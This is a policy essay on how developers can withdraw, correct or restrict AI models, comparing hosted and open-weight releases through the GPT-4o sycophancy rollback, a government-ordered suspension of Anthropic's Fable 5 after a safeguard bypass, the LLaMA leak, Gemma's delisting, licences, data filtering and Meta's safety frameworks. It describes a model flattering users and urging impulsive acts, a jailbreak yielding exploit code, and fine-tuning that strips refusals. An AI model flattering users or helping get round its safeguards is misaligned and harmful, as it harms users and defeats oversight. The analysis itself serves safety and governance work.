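OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a day-by-day account of the flattering GPT-4o update. The company began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. Staff watched usage and feedback over the weekend and by Sunday could see that the model was misbehaving. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It announced the rollback in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and published the longer account on 2 May.

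OpenAI also had to find the cause to repair the model properly. It believes that several changes, including the new use of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, together weakened the training signal that had limited flattery. In response, it added tests for flattery to its pre-launch checks.

OpenAI could have avoided the episode. Some of its expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but the company launched the update anyway because it scored well on tests and the small group of users who tried it liked it. The rollback limited the consequences to a few days.

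The table marks how well each step would work if the weights were public. The marks are inferences from this withdrawal and three others, by Anthropic, Meta and Google.

| Step | With public weights | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Learn of the harm | Weakened | Downloaded copies send the developer no usage records, but users, researchers and journalists can still report problems. |
| Contain it | Lost for downloaded copies | The developer can stop offering the model and ask others to stop, but it cannot switch off a copy. |
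| Repair the model | Weakened | The developer can publish a corrected version, but users decide whether to install it. |
| Notify others | Weakened | The developer can publish a warning, but it has no full list of the people running the model. |
| Report to authorities | Kept | The developer needs only its own staff, though it may have less to report. |

Even OpenAI's Sunday-night fix would not have worked on downloaded copies, because whoever runs a copy can write its system prompt.

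### How the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the company received a government order under export controls. Fortune (2026) reported that the order barred Anthropic from distributing the models to any foreign national, including its own non-citizen employees.

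Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirmed that all its other models stayed available, including Claude Opus 4.8, the latest of them.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic thought the order was a mistake. It wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit code. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 took very little away from attackers.

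Anthropic fixed the bypass anyway. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. It sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8 instead. The government approved access to Mythos 5 for some US organizations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

This is good evidence that a developer can withdraw a hosted model quickly, but weak evidence that it would choose to, because Anthropic was obeying an order it disagreed with. OpenAI's rollback is better evidence of willingness because no government had ordered it.

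The Anthropic case also shows how precisely a developer can control a hosted model. Anthropic could return Mythos 5 to some organizations before others, and its new classifier protected every conversation without users having to install anything. If the government had sent Meta the same order about Muse Spark Open three days after its release, Meta could have closed its download page that evening. But people abroad who had already downloaded the weights could have kept using them, and a new classifier would have worked only for those who chose to install it.

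### Meta's takedown requests and Google's delisting

Meta has already tried once to stop model weights from spreading. On 24 February 2023 it offered its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access and accepted a noncommercial licence. About a week later, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, somebody posted the whole package on the forum 4chan as a torrent. Torrent users download pieces of a file from one another's computers, so there is no central server to shut down. Other users soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face.

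Meta responded to the LLaMA leak with copyright takedown requests. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that one GitHub user's copy had gone offline after such a request. GitHub (2023) published another notice, dated 20 March, and applied it to a network of 403 repositories, the online folders in which programmers share their work. The requests had some effect on sites that obey them, but they didn't contain the model. In June, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023) quoted the two senators' complaint that LLaMA was "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight".

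Meta would have even weaker legal grounds for removing copies of some of its current models. It could object to copies of LLaMA because it had licensed the model only to approved researchers, but Muse Glimmer's Apache 2.0 licence permanently allows anyone who follows its terms to copy and distribute the model. If Meta found a dangerous fault in Muse Glimmer, it could ask websites to remove copies, but it would have no copyright claim against people who were following the licence.

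Google came closer to a safety withdrawal when it removed Gemma, its family of open-weight models, from AI Studio, a website where developers try out Google's models, though it didn't describe the removal that way. It announced the removal on 31 October 2025, after US Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had invented criminal allegations against her, with links to fake news articles. According to VentureBeat, Google explained that non-developers had been using Gemma in AI Studio to ask factual questions, and that it wanted to prevent confusion. Some people date the removal to November, possibly because Fortune (2025) reported it on 3 November.

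Gemma stayed available through Google's API, and its weights stayed public. *Checkpoints*, part of Google's documentation for the model, still explains how to download Gemma 3 from Kaggle.

Senator Marsha Blackburn argued in a letter of 21 November that the removal did nothing about the developers who had already built the same weights into hundreds of applications (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability*, 2025). She told Google to shut its models down until it could control them, but Google could not have shut down the copies of Gemma that people had already downloaded.

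Google could have done more, but it chose to leave the API running and the downloads in place, so the case doesn't show how much a determined attempt at delisting would achieve. Blackburn's letter said Gemma had been downloaded more than 200 million times. By August 2026 the total had reached a billion, according to The Next Web's *Google says Gemma has passed a billion downloads*. Google did not break that number down by model, so it's impossible to say how many downloads of the version Blackburn had complained about came after Google removed it from AI Studio.

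### Why a corrected version leaves the old copies running

Downloaded weights are just files. Unlike most phone apps, they don't contact the developer to check for updates or install them. When the developer releases a corrected version, each user has to hear about it, download it, test it and switch over.

Derivative models make faults harder to correct. Suppose a hospital has fine-tuned Muse Spark Open on its medical records and Meta then publishes a corrected version. The hospital's model is based on the old weights and may still have the fault. To remove it, the hospital would probably have to repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected weights and check the result again. A software company that had adapted the hospital's model for other clinics would have to wait for the hospital before starting its own repair. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models often go through many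 such stages of alteration and redistribution, sometimes in several countries.

Other users will not want the correction. Someone who downloaded a model because it helps write malware has reason to keep the version that does it best. People can also like a model that flatters them, as users who tried OpenAI's GPT-4o update before launch did. If that model's weights had been public, some of the people most at risk from a model that encouraged their worst impulses might have kept it.

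The developer can still reduce how many people use the faulty version. Casper and colleagues accept that ending service can make a model much less accessible. The largest reduction would probably come from hosting providers. If Together AI and Groq replaced a faulty version of Muse Spark Open with a corrected one, their customers would get the correction without doing anything, much as ChatGPT's users did. But Meta would have to persuade the providers to make the replacement or have a contract that required it.

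Download sites are less dependable because removing the original model leaves its derivatives available, often under different names. Casper and colleagues also report that sites such as Hugging Face struggle to identify and remove models that break the sites' existing rules.

Warnings help people who want to avoid the harm. The hospital could stop using its model on the day the warning came out, before a correction existed. But attackers can also use a detailed warning to learn which version to look for, so a developer might reasonably describe a dangerous fault only in general terms until the hosts had replaced the model. This problem doesn't arise with a fault like Gemma's false accusations, because people who rely on the model need to know about it and attackers gain little from the details.

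Copies that nobody can withdraw can also be useful. VentureBeat drew a different lesson from the Gemma episode than Blackburn did, and advised companies to save their work before a developer removes the model it depends on. Fable 5's users lost access for almost three weeks over what Anthropic called a misunderstanding. Someone with a downloaded model could have kept working. Whether that is good depends on whether the withdrawal was justified, because a downloaded copy survives in either case.

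A developer could still make a withdrawal promise it can keep. For example, it could promise to take down its own download links within 24 hours of confirming a severe fault, ask a published list of hosts to stop serving the model, and post a warning. This is much less than a promise to withdraw the model, but it commits the developer to specific actions that it could fail to take. Outsiders could check the links and the time of the warning, and the hosts could confirm that they had received the request.

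### Finding the fault before publishing the weights

If a developer cannot recall a model after publishing its weights, the obvious alternative is to look for faults before then. A staged release that publishes the weights last lets the developer withdraw the model at any earlier stage, as long as nobody else has the full weights.

The hosted cases suggest that even a short hosted stage before the weights are published would catch some problems. OpenAI recognized the fault in GPT-4o three days after the rollout began, and the bypass for Fable 5 led to a government order three days after launch. A developer that hosted either model for a month first would have found the problem before publishing the weights.

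The size of each stage matters, though. OpenAI first tried its update on a small number of users, with encouraging results, and the problem became clear only after the update had reached everyone. A developer that tests a model with a few hundred selected customers before publishing the weights might miss this sort of fault.

A release stage limited to approved researchers can still lead to a leak if they receive the weights. Meta released LLaMA this way and lost control of the weights in about a week. The same could happen under the proposal by Özcan and colleagues to give some models' weights to vetted researchers. Özcan and colleagues also suggest a sandbox, which avoids this risk.

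Casper and colleagues discuss ways to give people part of a model, such as **split deployment**, where some of the model runs on the user's machine and the rest on the developer's server. The developer can stop the service by switching off its part. A text model runs more slowly this way because the two machines have to communicate for every word or piece of a word. Attackers can also reconstruct the missing part fairly easily if it is small, and researchers don't yet know how much harder this becomes as the model and the missing part get larger.

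Another approach ties a model to particular secure hardware, but few users have that hardware. A third uses **homomorphic encryption**, a way of computing on encrypted data without decrypting it. The developer would publish an encrypted model, and only the developer could encrypt users' requests for it. Current methods can handle models with tens of millions of weights, but Muse Spark Open has more than 8,000 times as many. These arrangements let the developer withdraw the model only because users cannot run the full model on their own, and for that reason Casper and colleagues don't count any of them as open-weight releases.

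They found that developers' technical reports mentioned staged deployment no more than they mentioned provenance. Meta did host Muse Spark 1.2 for about two months before publishing its weights. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that Meta had not decided whether to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.3 when it launched that model in September 2026. Meta can still withdraw Muse Spark 1.3 until it publishes the weights.

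A staged release does not help with faults that take longer to appear than the stages last. A developer that hosts a model for two months before releasing the weights might learn that the model flatters people, but not that criminals will find a new use for it a year later.

### What the law requires after an incident

California and New York both require developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, these include cases where a catastrophic risk materializes or where losing control of a model causes death or injury, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Developers have 15 days from discovery to notify the state's Office of Emergency Services. Brookings notes that they have only 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public.

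New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The limit is 24 hours for imminent risks of death or serious injury, according to Wikipedia's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The same article lists two further kinds of incident under the act: unauthorized access to weights that leads to death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer outside a test to get around controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

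Developers still have a duty to report incidents after publishing a model's weights. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that the act defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model, so the duty doesn't depend on who runs the model. A hosting provider such as Groq might see an incident involving Muse Spark Open but would apparently have no duty to report it, because it did not train the model. Meta would have the duty but might never hear of the incident, and California's 15-day reporting period would not begin until it did.

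A host or a victim could fill part of this gap by voluntarily reporting an incident. The text of SB 53 published by Sidley Austin provides for reports from members of the public as well as developers, and IRMI describes a similar arrangement in New York.

The terms on which New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the bill also cover derivative models. As quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), they allow a developer to describe the limits of its knowledge when an unaffiliated third party has modified the model. This is sensible, since Meta can't report what it doesn't know, but an honest report could add little to what the press had already published.

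Many incidents will fall below the reporting threshold. OpenAI's flattering update, the LLaMA leak, Gemma's false accusations and the bypass for Fable 5 probably would have, because none led to a known catastrophe, death or injury of the kind these laws describe. A developer could comply with both laws without ever reporting a problem it considered serious enough to withdraw a model.

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the law's category for the most capable ones, to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay, together with possible corrective measures. Article 53 exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, but Kitson explains that the exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. Constantin expects a frontier release to fall into this category. If regulators put Muse Spark Open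 there, Meta would have to meet the duties in both articles even though the model's weights are open. Even without systemic risk, the commercial limits in the model's licence might disqualify it from the open-source exemption.

Meta has refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, which is meant to help companies comply with the act, so it has made no promises under the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, has suggested that Europe's approach to regulation is flawed. Refusing to sign doesn't remove any of Meta's legal duties. According to Kitson, the European Commission could fine Meta up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for neglecting them.

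These reporting duties don't give governments the power to recall a model. Reports can help officials warn hospitals or investigate an attack, but they don't stop the model from running. However, the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, and Article 93 of the EU's act lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall one. If Meta received such a request about Muse Spark Open, it could stop distributing the weights, end any service of its own and ask hosts to do the same. But it couldn't retrieve the copy on a programmer's two Mac Studios, even under threat of a 3% fine.

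## Restricting fine-tuning and keeping safeguards in place

The owner of those two Mac Studios can change the model as well as keep it. Meta encourages this in its launch announcement, which recommends a PyTorch tool for tuning Muse Spark Open further. A company that wants hospitals and law firms to adapt its model can hardly promise that nobody will fine-tune it. It can forbid harmful fine-tuning in its licence, or try to build a model on which harmful fine-tuning works poorly.

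The developer of a hosted model can refuse to offer fine-tuning, or it can run the fine-tuning on its own servers, reject some of a customer's examples and test the altered model before the customer uses it. These checks sometimes fail, and Casper and colleagues cite several papers in which researchers brought out harmful behavior through such services. But a developer that learns of such a failure can delete the altered model and tighten its checks.

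### What the licences allow and forbid

*Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) lists the main restrictions in the Muse Model License, which covers Muse Spark Open. Products that use the model must display the words "Built with Muse". A company that deploys it and makes more than $20 million a month across its whole business needs a separate licence. Users must also follow an acceptable use policy. These restrictions all apply to altered versions of the model and to its outputs.

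Of these terms, only the acceptable use policy seems meant mainly to prevent harm. Meta's policy for an earlier model, the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, gives an idea of what such a document contains. Users agree not to use the model for malware, violence, disinformation or military work, among many other things, and not to "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures".

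Yet Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) gives the same users the right to modify the model and own their modifications. Whether fine-tuning breaks the rules therefore depends on its purpose. Casper and colleagues report that even well-meant fine-tuning can bring out harmful behavior. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes Llama 4 on medical records and the new model starts answering dangerous questions that the original refused. The hospital wouldn't have broken the rule on safety measures, because it didn't intend the change. If it noticed the problem, though, another clause would require it to tell its users about the danger.

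No technical measure enforces some of the terms. For example, the Llama 4 policy withholds the rights to the multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text) from companies based in the European Union, but the files would still run if a company in Paris downloaded them.

Meta attached far fewer conditions to Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion weights according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Its Apache 2.0 licence requires people who redistribute it to include the licence text, keep the existing notices and mark the files they changed. The licence has no list of forbidden uses. Someone could remove Muse Glimmer's refusals, publish the result and comply with every term. Baseten, which hosts Muse Spark Open, mentions a usage policy for Muse Glimmer as well, but Meta would need some basis outside Apache 2.0 to hold downloaders to it.

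### Enforcing a licence against an unknown user

Under the Llama 4 licence, Meta may end the agreement with anyone who breaks its terms, and that person must then delete the model and stop using it. Unlike with an account ban, Meta has to rely on the user to delete the model.

Suppose the programmer from the earlier example uses a downloaded copy of Llama 4 to write malware. Meta would first have to hear about it. The policy gives an email address for reporting violations, but whoever found the malware would have to know that it came from Llama. Meta would then have to identify the programmer and sue in California, whose courts have exclusive jurisdiction over disputes about the licence. If the programmer lived abroad, Meta might also have to persuade a foreign court to enforce the judgment. Even if Meta succeeded, it could not confirm that the programmer had deleted every copy of the model.

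Meta may know a little more about people who download Muse Spark Open. According to Mixpeek, a software company, the weights are gated on Hugging Face, so people have to log in and accept conditions before they can download them there. The resulting list of accounts could help Meta find a business that signed up under its real name, but not someone who used a false name or got the files from a friend.

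For the worst uses, criminal law matters more than the licence. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Police can search homes and seize computers, and they don't need to show that anyone accepted a developer's terms. But they usually act after the harm, and they have to find the person, as a developer enforcing a licence would.

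In 2024, researchers linked to China's military were reported to have used Llama. Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibited military uses, as the Llama 4 policy does. The *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (September 2024) has the same clauses on termination and California courts as the Llama 4 licence. Under terms like these, Meta could say publicly that it had not authorized the use, declare the licence over, demand that the researchers delete the model, and sue them. None of these steps would have stopped the model from running in China. Even against named researchers, a California judgment would have little effect if they and their employer had nothing in the United States to lose.

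A large American hosting provider, by contrast, would probably obey a letter from Meta's lawyers. But Lambert expects Meta to pursue only egregious violations of the Muse licence, which no court has tested, and thinks many users will ignore its terms. He writes that almost nobody complied when Meta required a similar "Built with Llama" label. If Meta rarely enforces a labelling rule that anyone can check by looking at a website, it seems unlikely to do better with rules about what people do on their own machines.

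A use policy still carries more legal weight than a recommendation. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) points out that developers also publish model cards, which describe a model and may list uses it isn't meant for, but that these are not legally binding. Meta's model card for Muse Spark Open recommends deploying it "with additional guardrails suited to the specific use case". Ignoring this advice would not in itself breach an agreement.

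Almost all the promises in these documents are made by the user. Under the Llama 4 licence, Meta "may" terminate the agreement, but it has no duty to do so. Meta would therefore break no promise if it never enforced the licence against anyone. Developers have also rarely told the public much about enforcement. The Stanford Center for Research on Foundation Models (2024) reported that all ten leading developers it examined in 2023 published their rules, but only three disclosed how they enforced them, and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them.

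Meta could make a promise about enforcement that is specific enough to be broken. For example, it could commit to answering every report of a violation within 30 days and publishing each year how many licences it had ended. People who sent in reports could check for themselves whether Meta answered in time. However, the promise would only cover Meta's diligence, and keeping it would reveal very little about how many people had removed the safeguards.

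### Why trained refusals leave the knowledge in place

A language model acquires most of its knowledge during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when it learns to predict text. The text contains trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). The developer then trains the model on a much smaller set of examples, some of which show how to refuse dangerous requests.

This later training changes how the model responds to a question about a dangerous virus, but it doesn't erase what the model learned about viruses from millions of web pages and scientific papers. *The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer for people in policy, calls refusal training "behavioral, not epistemic", meaning that the model learns to decline to use knowledge it still has. According to the UK AI Security Institute, people can remove such safeguards from open-weight models quickly and cheaply.

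Developers can try to delete dangerous knowledge from a model after pretraining, which researchers call unlearning. Casper and colleagues report that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has absorbed it. Facts about viruses, for example, are spread across the model rather than stored in one place.

Harmful fine-tuning can also either remove a model's refusals or teach it something new, and a defense against one may not work against the other. Strengthening refusals, as Meta tried to do for Muse Spark Open with extra safety training, addresses only the first. If a model never learned the dangerous material, removing its refusals helps an attacker much less, and the attacker has to train the model on that material.

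### Leaving dangerous biology out of the training data

The UK AI Security Institute tested this idea with the University of Oxford and the non-profit AI research group EleutherAI in a project called Deep Ignorance (2025). The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data for some models and left the data unfiltered for others, to see what difference the filtering made.

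The filtering ran in several stages, so the checks that needed more computing power ran on only part of the data. It added less than 1% to the computing power needed for training. Models trained on the filtered data scored close to random guessing on tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and about as well as the unfiltered models on general abilities.

The researchers then simulated an attacker who has the weights. They fine-tuned the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, roughly the length of 2,000 long novels. The filtered models still scored well below the unfiltered model on the biology tests. According to the UK AI Security Institute, filtering was more than ten times as resistant to such fine-tuning as defenses added after pretraining.

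Filtering protects open-weight models much better than a licence can, because the protection is part of every copy, including those that reach people who never saw the terms of use. Users can't switch it off because there is no separate safeguard to disable. Anthropic separately found that filtering reduced harmful abilities while preserving useful ones.

Filtering has serious limits, however. The most important is that a model can use information it never learned if somebody supplies that information along with the question. A person might paste in a scientific paper or connect the model to a search engine, and the filtered models could use dangerous material provided this way. The developer of a hosted model could block the search or check its results, but the developer of an open-weight model has no control over which documents people give it.

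The researchers tried combining filtering with circuit breaking, a kind of training that disrupts a model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful material. The combination helped. But no defense they tested withstood both fine-tuning and information supplied at the time of use, and a serious attacker would have no reason to use only one of these methods.

Muse Spark Open has about 118 times as many weights as the models in the study, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which may learn more from each example, need more thorough filtering. A larger model might learn a dangerous fact from a few documents the filter missed, or infer it from harmless ones. Although 300 million tokens is a lot of text, it is only 0.03% of a trillion, so a well-funded group could train on more than the researchers did.

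Attempts to filter a larger model's data have had less success. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that one version of filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss. They suspect that the details of the filtering matter a great deal, but they can't make precise comparisons because developers often don't publish how much data they removed. The UK AI Security Institute says that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have all reported looking into filtering out some harmful content, but that none has published how well its current methods work.

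Filtering also works better for some dangers than for others. The studies that Casper and colleagues review suggest that it works when a developer removes a whole field of science or engineering, but doesn't work well for narrow scientific topics or general tendencies such as rudeness. It is especially awkward for cybersecurity, because a model has to understand how attacks work to find and repair weaknesses. Removing material on hacking would probably make the model much less useful to the defenders Zuckerberg hopes will use it.

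Filtering mistakes are also expensive. The Deep Ignorance filter removed many harmless documents along with the dangerous ones. This caused no obvious damage in the study, but a company selling a model to biologists would want to know exactly what was missing. If the filter misses too much dangerous material, the developer may not find out until the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again.

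The UK AI Security Institute's technical staff rank training data curation as one of the two most important techniques for open-weight models. They and some of Casper's coauthors on the survey helped run Deep Ignorance, so they might be expected to rate the technique highly. The ranking still seems reasonable, mainly because the alternatives have performed badly.

### Training a model to resist tampering

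One alternative is **tamper-resistant training**, which tries to make a finished model hard to alter in harmful ways. During training, a developer might simulate an attacker's fine-tuning, see how the model changes, and adjust the weights so that the same attack would achieve less. If this worked well, the developer could leave the biology in the training data and guard against its misuse afterward.

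Attempts to restrict fine-tuning haven't worked well so far. The UK AI Security Institute writes that people can undo current methods in minutes with dozens of training examples. By contrast, training on 300 million tokens failed to bring the filtered models up to the level of the unfiltered one. An attacker needs to find only one way of altering the model that the developer didn't anticipate, and can keep trying on a private copy for as long as it takes.

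Casper and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to make removing them too much work. That could still be valuable. If an attack that now takes an afternoon took a team of specialists a month, far fewer people would manage it. But nobody could hold a developer to a promise of "tamper-resistant" weights unless the developer specified how much effort an attack would take and which attackers the weights should resist.

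Another approach is to change what a model learns about AI. *The Open-Weight Problem* describes experiments in which researchers added more text about well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining data. The rate of misaligned behavior (roughly, acting against what people intended) fell from 45% to 9%. Adding the text only during the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit, which would make the method cheaper to adopt. The effect weakened after the usual later training but didn't disappear.

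The explainer suggests that good behavior learned this early might be harder to remove. That may be true, but behavior survives a developer's ordinary training much more easily than it survives deliberate attempts to remove it. The experiments also measured how a model behaves by itself, not whether it helps a person who is planning an attack.

### Testing the model with its safeguards removed

A developer of open weights can't promise that users will leave the safeguards in place, but it can promise to test how the model behaves without them and to consider the results before releasing the weights. The UK AI Security Institute calls this kind of worst-case test a crucial step for open-weight releases, and Meta has its own rule on testing against adversaries who retrain a model.

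*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, is the best-known example. OpenAI removed the model's refusals and also trained it to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields, biology and cybersecurity. It called this training malicious fine-tuning. Removing the refusals alone would have shown only what the model already knew.

For biology, OpenAI trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web while it worked. Deep Ignorance found that models can use information supplied at the time of use, so testing the model's memory alone would have missed much of what an attacker could do with it. For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained the model on capture-the-flag challenges, practice exercises where the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

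The altered model did worse overall than o3, which was below OpenAI's "High" risk threshold in both fields. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was not much more dangerous than existing open-weight models, though it might add slightly to what people could do in biology.

The study is good evidence that a developer can run such a test before release and report the results, but weaker evidence about the worst that could happen. OpenAI's staff had expertise and computing power that few attackers could match in 2025, but they had limited time, while attackers have been able to keep working since then. Fine-tuning methods also improve, as do the search tools and other software that people connect to a model. Somebody else might do better with the same weights, so the scores are best read as a minimum.

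OpenAI also chose the tests, the threshold and the comparison models. An outside auditor with full access to the weights could have repeated the fine-tuning before release. The UK AI Security Institute's other top-ranked technique is an audit of this kind.

A promise modeled on the study would need to be more specific than "we tested the model with its safeguards removed", which a developer could keep by removing the refusals, asking a few questions and writing down the answers. A better version might read, "Before publishing any model's weights, we will fine-tune the model for biology and for hacking, with web access and at least a stated amount of computing power. We will publish the scores, and if they cross our threshold, we will keep the weights private." This wording is illustrative, but a developer could keep the whole promise without controlling any downloaded copies.

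Outsiders would also have some chance of catching a poor test. If the developer published the weights without any scores, the breach would be obvious on the day of release. If it published scores, researchers could fine-tune the same weights and compare their results. This would be expensive for a model the size of Muse Spark Open, and few universities would want to collect the dangerous training material. If a team did manage it and got much higher scores than the developer had reported, the developer would have to explain the difference. The higher scores wouldn't prove that the developer had broken its promise, since the team might have used a better method.

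## What Meta has promised and which promises survive open release

Meta's rule about testing models against people who can retrain them comes from its safety framework. The company has named three such frameworks in twenty months. It published the first, the Frontier AI Framework, in February 2025, when its leading models had open weights (Meta, 2025). It renamed the second version the Advanced AI Scaling Framework and dated it 7 April 2026, the month it launched Muse Spark as a closed model. By October it had evaluated Muse Spark Open under a Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework.

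Version 2 of Meta's framework, from April 2026, covers catastrophic risks in three areas: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control over AI systems. It counts huge-scale scams run by AI as a cyber risk. It would not cover a chatbot that flatters people or a fake email to schools in Peru.

The framework also applies only to what Meta calls Frontier AI. A model qualifies if Meta used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train it, if it is likely to be more capable in one of the three areas than Meta's existing models, or if it is likely to match a model that Meta has already judged dangerous without safeguards. Muse Glimmer, which anyone can download, probably doesn't qualify. By a common rule of thumb (six calculations per weight for each token of training text), a model with 30 billion weights would need more than 550 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶. If Muse Glimmer doesn't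 qualify, the framework contains no promises about it.

### From "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations"

Both versions sort models into three levels of risk and set measures for each level. Meta uses the term "mitigations" for safeguards and other steps that reduce a model's risk.

| Risk threshold | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | "Stop development": pause, investigate, and go no further until adequate mitigations exist | "Develop with Mitigations": continue only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels |
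| High | "Do not release": limit access to a core research team and reduce the risk to moderate | "Deploy with mitigations": deploy only if tested mitigations reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
| Moderate | "Release" | "Deploy" |

In the change log at the end of version 2, Meta lists these new labels and acknowledges that it may now proceed at every level if its mitigations work.

The old labels sounded stricter than the rules they stood for. Under "Do not release", Meta would try to reduce the risk to moderate, a level at which it could release the model. Under "Stop development", it would pause to investigate whether other barriers would prevent a catastrophe. If so, Meta could add new threat scenarios to the framework and lower the model's risk level to high.

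Even so, the new wording makes the rule about release harder to break. In 2025 Meta also wrote that it would not release a model externally if its evaluations rated the model high. Anyone who learned of such a rating and then saw the model released could have asked Meta to explain. The new rule can allow such a release. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), dated 9 July, records that the model reached the high threshold before mitigations, though not for loss of control. Meta released it after judging that several layers of mitigations had reduced the risk to moderate or lower. To show a breach, an outsider would have to prove that the mitigations weren't good enough, and Meta's own executives make that judgment.

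Other changes should cause more models to reach the thresholds. In 2025 a model was critical if it would "uniquely enable" an attack, meaning that the attack wouldn't happen without it. The main standard in version 2 is whether a model could "substantially contribute", which Meta defines as being a material factor. Suppose a group could build a weapon from textbooks in three years, and a model cut that to one year. The model might well have contributed substantially, even though it would not have uniquely enabled the attack. The difference is smaller at the high threshold, where the 2025 test was already "significant uplift".

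The change log omits two more changes in the same direction. The first version covered only catastrophes that nobody could cause with "existing tools and resources". As rival models improved, Meta could have argued that an attack those models made possible was no longer new. Version 2 instead measures against what people could do without general-purpose AI, which largely removes the moving baseline that Özcan and colleagues criticize. Meta also changed the target in one of its cyberattack scenarios from a fully patched company network protected by the best security practices, as it was in 2025, to one with typical security, which is easier to break into.

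Version 2 also adds new promises, including to publish preparedness reports and to update the framework every year. In 2025 Meta wrote only that it expected to update the framework, so it broke no promise by taking 14 months to do so. The same delay after April 2026 would break the promise of a yearly update. Version 2 makes Meta's central promise about release harder to break, but the new promises about publication are much easier for outsiders to check.

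The October framework may have changed any of this. When Meta announced Muse Spark Open, it said that the new framework covers the most severe risks and that the model had met the framework's thresholds for release. In the announcement, Meta didn't explain how those thresholds differ from April's or whether "Deploy with mitigations" is still the rule. Version 2 requires Meta to publish a justification whenever it modifies the framework, so a successor without one would look like a broken promise. Meta could argue, though, that it had written a new document rather than modified the old one.

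The new framework would also be the natural place for the independent board that Zuckerberg promised in August, four months after version 2. Under version 2, two executives, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, make the release decision, with general oversight from Meta's board of directors.

### Fourteen promises, clause by clause

The table sorts fourteen of the main commitments in version 2 by what happens to each when Meta publishes a model's weights. The sorting and the verdicts are inferences from the commitments' wording.

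| Effect of open release | Promise | Breachable? | Who could detect a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened | Monitor whether chemical and biological safeguards still work after deployment | Barely, since Meta sets no method or frequency | Meta's staff |
| Weakened | Monitor for malicious cyber use "across our products" | Yes, if Meta did no monitoring, but only for its own products | Meta's staff, or a regulator with access to its records |
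| Weakened | Keep developing chemical and biological safeguards after deployment | Barely, since Meta specifies no amount of work | Meta's staff |
| Weakened | Keep mitigations on a model above an operational threshold "throughout the model lifecycle" | Yes, and publishing the weights may itself be the breach | Researchers, if Meta publishes the model's rating |
| Weakened | Protect the weights from theft and tampering | Yes, until Meta publishes them | Meta's staff, or anyone if stolen weights appear online |
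| Survives | Assess the risks and assign a threshold before deployment | Yes | Meta's staff, or readers of a report that lacks the assessment |
| Survives | Deploy a high-risk model only if mitigations reduce the risk to moderate or lower | Yes, but Meta judges whether they do | Meta's staff, or researchers who test the model |
| Survives | Publish a preparedness report on each frontier release | Yes, though "in a timely manner" sets no deadline | Anyone |
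| Survives | Update that report promptly when the risk changes materially | Yes, though "promptly" sets no deadline | Anyone who knows of the change |
| Survives | Identify incidents and report critical ones "as appropriate" | Barely, apart from what the law requires | Meta's staff or the authorities |
| Survives | Publish a description of how models should behave, and test results against it | Yes, though with no deadline | Anyone |
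| Survives | Update the framework at least every twelve months and give reasons for changes | Yes, by a known date | Anyone |
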